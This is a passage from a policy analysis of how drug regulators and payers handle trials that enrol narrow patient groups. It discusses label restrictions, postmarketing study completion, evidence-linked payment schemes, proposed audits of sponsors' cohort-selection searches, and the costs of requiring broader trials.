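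Regulators who grant a narrow label for a narrow trial therefore also have to require a real test for the broad label. Otherwise sponsors can profit when a drug is approved for all patients by chance, as they did in the model of Ondra and colleagues.

The FDA often limits labels in this way, but not consistently. In June 2021 it approved aducanumab (Aduhelm), an earlier Alzheimer's antibody, without restricting the stage of disease. A month later it changed the label to recommend starting treatment in the mild stages that the trials had studied. Donanemab's label omits the tau requirement, and a fifth of the labels that Feldman and colleagues examined went beyond the trials.

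The evidence that narrow labels would make sponsors run broader trials comes mainly from models. But American doctors are allowed to prescribe a drug outside its label, and they sometimes do, as when spironolactone spread to patients with weak kidneys. A narrow label has much more effect when insurers refuse to pay for other uses, as some did with edaravone.

### Trials after approval

The FDA can also approve a drug and have the sponsor study it further. Some of these studies are legally required, and the company commits to others voluntarily. This is established practice, and how well it works depends on how one measures success.

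*Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a *JAMA Network Open* paper which found that sponsors had completed the postmarketing studies for nearly nine out of ten drugs that had them. In fiscal year 2024, 70% of open postmarketing requirements (1,147 of 1,636) and 80% of open commitments (307 of 386) were on schedule, according to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*.

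Jerry Avorn, a professor of medicine at Harvard, was less impressed by earlier figures. In CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed*, he points out that the share of requirements fulfilled in a year had never exceeded 49%, and that a study counts as "on schedule" if it meets a schedule the company negotiated. The FDA gave aducanumab's maker nine years for its follow-up trial, so the trial could not have counted as late before then. The two sets of figures are consistent. Companies seem to finish most of the studies eventually, but doctors may prescribe the drugs for years before the results arrive.

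A study completed after approval may also leave out the same patients that earlier trials excluded. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* examined voluntary commitments for drugs approved from 2009 to 2012. Most concerned manufacturing quality, 15% were clinical studies and fewer than one in ten were new clinical trials. For cancer drugs, *Reporting of Study Participant Demographic Characteristics and Demographic Representation* found too few older patients and too few Black patients in both the 77 studies from before approval and the 56 from after it. The FDA's cancer office has tried to correct part of this, and first attached a requirement or commitment about diversity to an approval in 2020, according to *Clinical Trial Diversity in Oncology*.

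These studies are harder to complete because they run after approval. A company whose label already covers group B can only lose sales if a study finds that the drug doesn't help them. Patients who can get the drug from their own doctor also have less reason to accept a 50% chance of placebo, and the FDA can release a company from a study that is no longer feasible. If the label began with group A and widened only after a trial in group B, the company would want to finish that trial quickly. This would apply the staged approach of Chugg and colleagues to groups of patients.

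### Payment tied to evidence

Insurers and health services can demand evidence about their own patients even when the regulator doesn't. In the European Union, joint clinical assessments have applied to new cancer drugs since January 2025 and are due to extend to all new medicines by 2030. National authorities specify the patient groups and existing treatments that matter to them, and the assessors report what the company's evidence shows for each. A company that left one of those groups out of its trial has little evidence to submit about that group. But each country still decides its own prices, and most of the pivotal trials now under assessment began before the system did, so it is too early to know whether it will lead companies to plan broader trials.

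Medicare, the American insurance program for people over 65, sometimes pays for a treatment only if the patient takes part in a study. The best example is lung volume reduction, a surgical treatment for emphysema. In the late 1990s, Medicare limited payment for the operation largely to patients in a randomized trial, which enrolled 1,218 people. The trial found that the operation prolonged life in patients with damage mainly in the upper lungs and a low capacity for exercise, but killed an alarming number of those with the weakest lungs. Medicare then paid for the patients likely to benefit and excluded the high-risk group. The trial took years, but it showed who should not have the treatment, which an enriched trial leaves unknown.

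Medicare asked for much less with donanemab. When the FDA approved the drug in 2024, Medicare covered it for patients whose doctors submitted data to a registry. A registry can count cases of brain bleeding, but it has no randomized comparison, so it can't show whether patients with little tau decline more slowly on the drug.

Outcome-based prices have the same weakness. In 2002, Britain's National Health Service agreed to pay for several multiple sclerosis drugs, and companies were to cut prices if patients deteriorated faster than predicted. After two years, the results were worse than predicted, but the scheme's advisers thought it was too soon to change prices. Later analyses used a different set of historical patients for comparison and were more favourable. Because there was no randomized control group, the price depended on which historical patients the analysts chose.

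The price formula also affects whom the company wants to treat. If a payer paid in proportion to the drug's effect, the company would earn 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 per person with the disease by treating only group A, and 0.22 by treating everyone. It would want everyone treated even at a burden of 0.25 standard deviations, where treating everyone does more harm than good. If the payer subtracted the burden from the effect before setting the price, the company would earn 0.075 by treating only group A and lose 0.03 by treating everyone.

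### Checks on the search

None of these incentives shows a reviewer how the sponsor chose its cohort. Three checks would help, and each extends something sponsors already do.

| Check | Practice now | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before the trial | Treatment, main outcomes, planned enrollment and study design | The search's objective, its data, and the best cohorts it rejected |
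| Report on screening | Number of people screened and main reasons for exclusion | Age, illnesses and later health of those screened out |
| Independent search | None required | A second search with patient benefit as the objective |

Registration would show the regulator how many cohorts the sponsor chose from, which the regulator doesn't know in the work on strategic selection. It would also show how much each exclusion raised the predicted chance of success. If the heart-failure program's second-best cohort included people over 70 and had almost the same predicted success, the sponsor would have trouble defending the age limit. Companies will object that competitors could learn from the list of cohorts, but they could file it with the regulator, which would keep it sealed until the trial ended.

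Reports on screening show how far the written criteria explain who took part. Outsiders can discuss the donanemab trial's tau requirement only because its report showed that tau scans excluded many candidates. Tracking screened-out people through their medical records would show whether they were sicker than the participants, but not what the drug would have done for them.

For the independent search, an auditor whom the sponsor doesn't choose would run the same kind of program on the same data, with a target population and treatment burden set by the regulator. In the example of groups A and B with a burden of 0.05, the auditor would report that a stratified trial has the same chance of approval as the sponsor's trial and gives patients about a fifth more benefit, but costs $20 million more. With a burden of 0.25, the auditor would find the sponsor's enriched design slightly better, as long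 as doctors gave the drug only to group A.

Its main weakness is that the auditor uses the same data as the sponsor. An auditor who independently searched the Mayo Clinic records would also have concluded that dapagliflozin harms most patients. The auditor should therefore check the model against a randomized trial first and refuse to rank cohorts if the two disagree badly.

Sponsors could also hide an unregistered search more easily than an unregistered trial, because a search can leave no trace, while a trial involves patients, hospitals and invoices. A company could run a hundred searches privately, pick the cohort it liked and register only a final search that selects it. Automatic logs and penalties for undisclosed searches would make this harder. The independent search would also help because it doesn't depend on the sponsor's honesty about earlier searches, but nobody appears to have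 tried it on a real pivotal trial.

### What stricter rules would cost

The most obvious drawback of requiring a stratified trial is that some useful drugs would never reach patients. At Ondra and colleagues' prices, the trial in group A costs $9.4 million and the stratified trial $29.4 million. With a 90% chance of success, the group A trial is worth running if approval would bring in more than about $10 million, and the stratified trial only if it would bring in more than about $33 million. Requiring the stratified trial would stop every drug between those two thresholds, including those that would have helped group A a great deal.

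Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, show the same problem with significance thresholds. In their model, companies decide whether to run a trial and how many patients to enroll, and the regulator cares about good drugs that never reach the market as well as bad ones that do. A strict threshold can keep out effective drugs with low revenue, such as those for rare diseases. They find that the usual 5% threshold suits a drug with median revenue in the three categories they examined, which implies it is too strict for some drugs and too loose for others.

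Banning selection could also reduce the amount of evidence. In the 2018 draft by Di Tillio and colleagues, an evaluator who could forbid a researcher to select results does better by allowing it, because the researcher then collects more data in the hope of a better result.

Broader trials can take longer, but not always. The stratified trial would add little recruitment time, because it recruits from nearly the same 560 people whom the sponsor would have to screen for group A anyway. An unselected trial with 90% power needs 868 people, so recruitment would take about 55% longer at the same rate of screening. If the drug works, some patients will die during the delay whom it could have saved. A drug as effective as dapagliflozin was in DAPA-HF would prevent about 1,500 deaths a year among 100,000 similar patients.

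Prices would probably also rise, at least for drugs with little competition. A company whose label covers 30% of patients has to charge more than three times as much per patient to earn as much as it would from a label covering everyone. Under an outcome-based contract, a company can set a higher starting price to allow for the refunds.

Regulators could limit these losses by asking for more evidence only when a drug is expected to be highly profitable and widely used. The extra $20 million would be prohibitive for a drug with $30 million in expected profit but trivial for one with $2 billion. Doctors are also more likely to give the more profitable drug to many patients of the kinds its trial left out.
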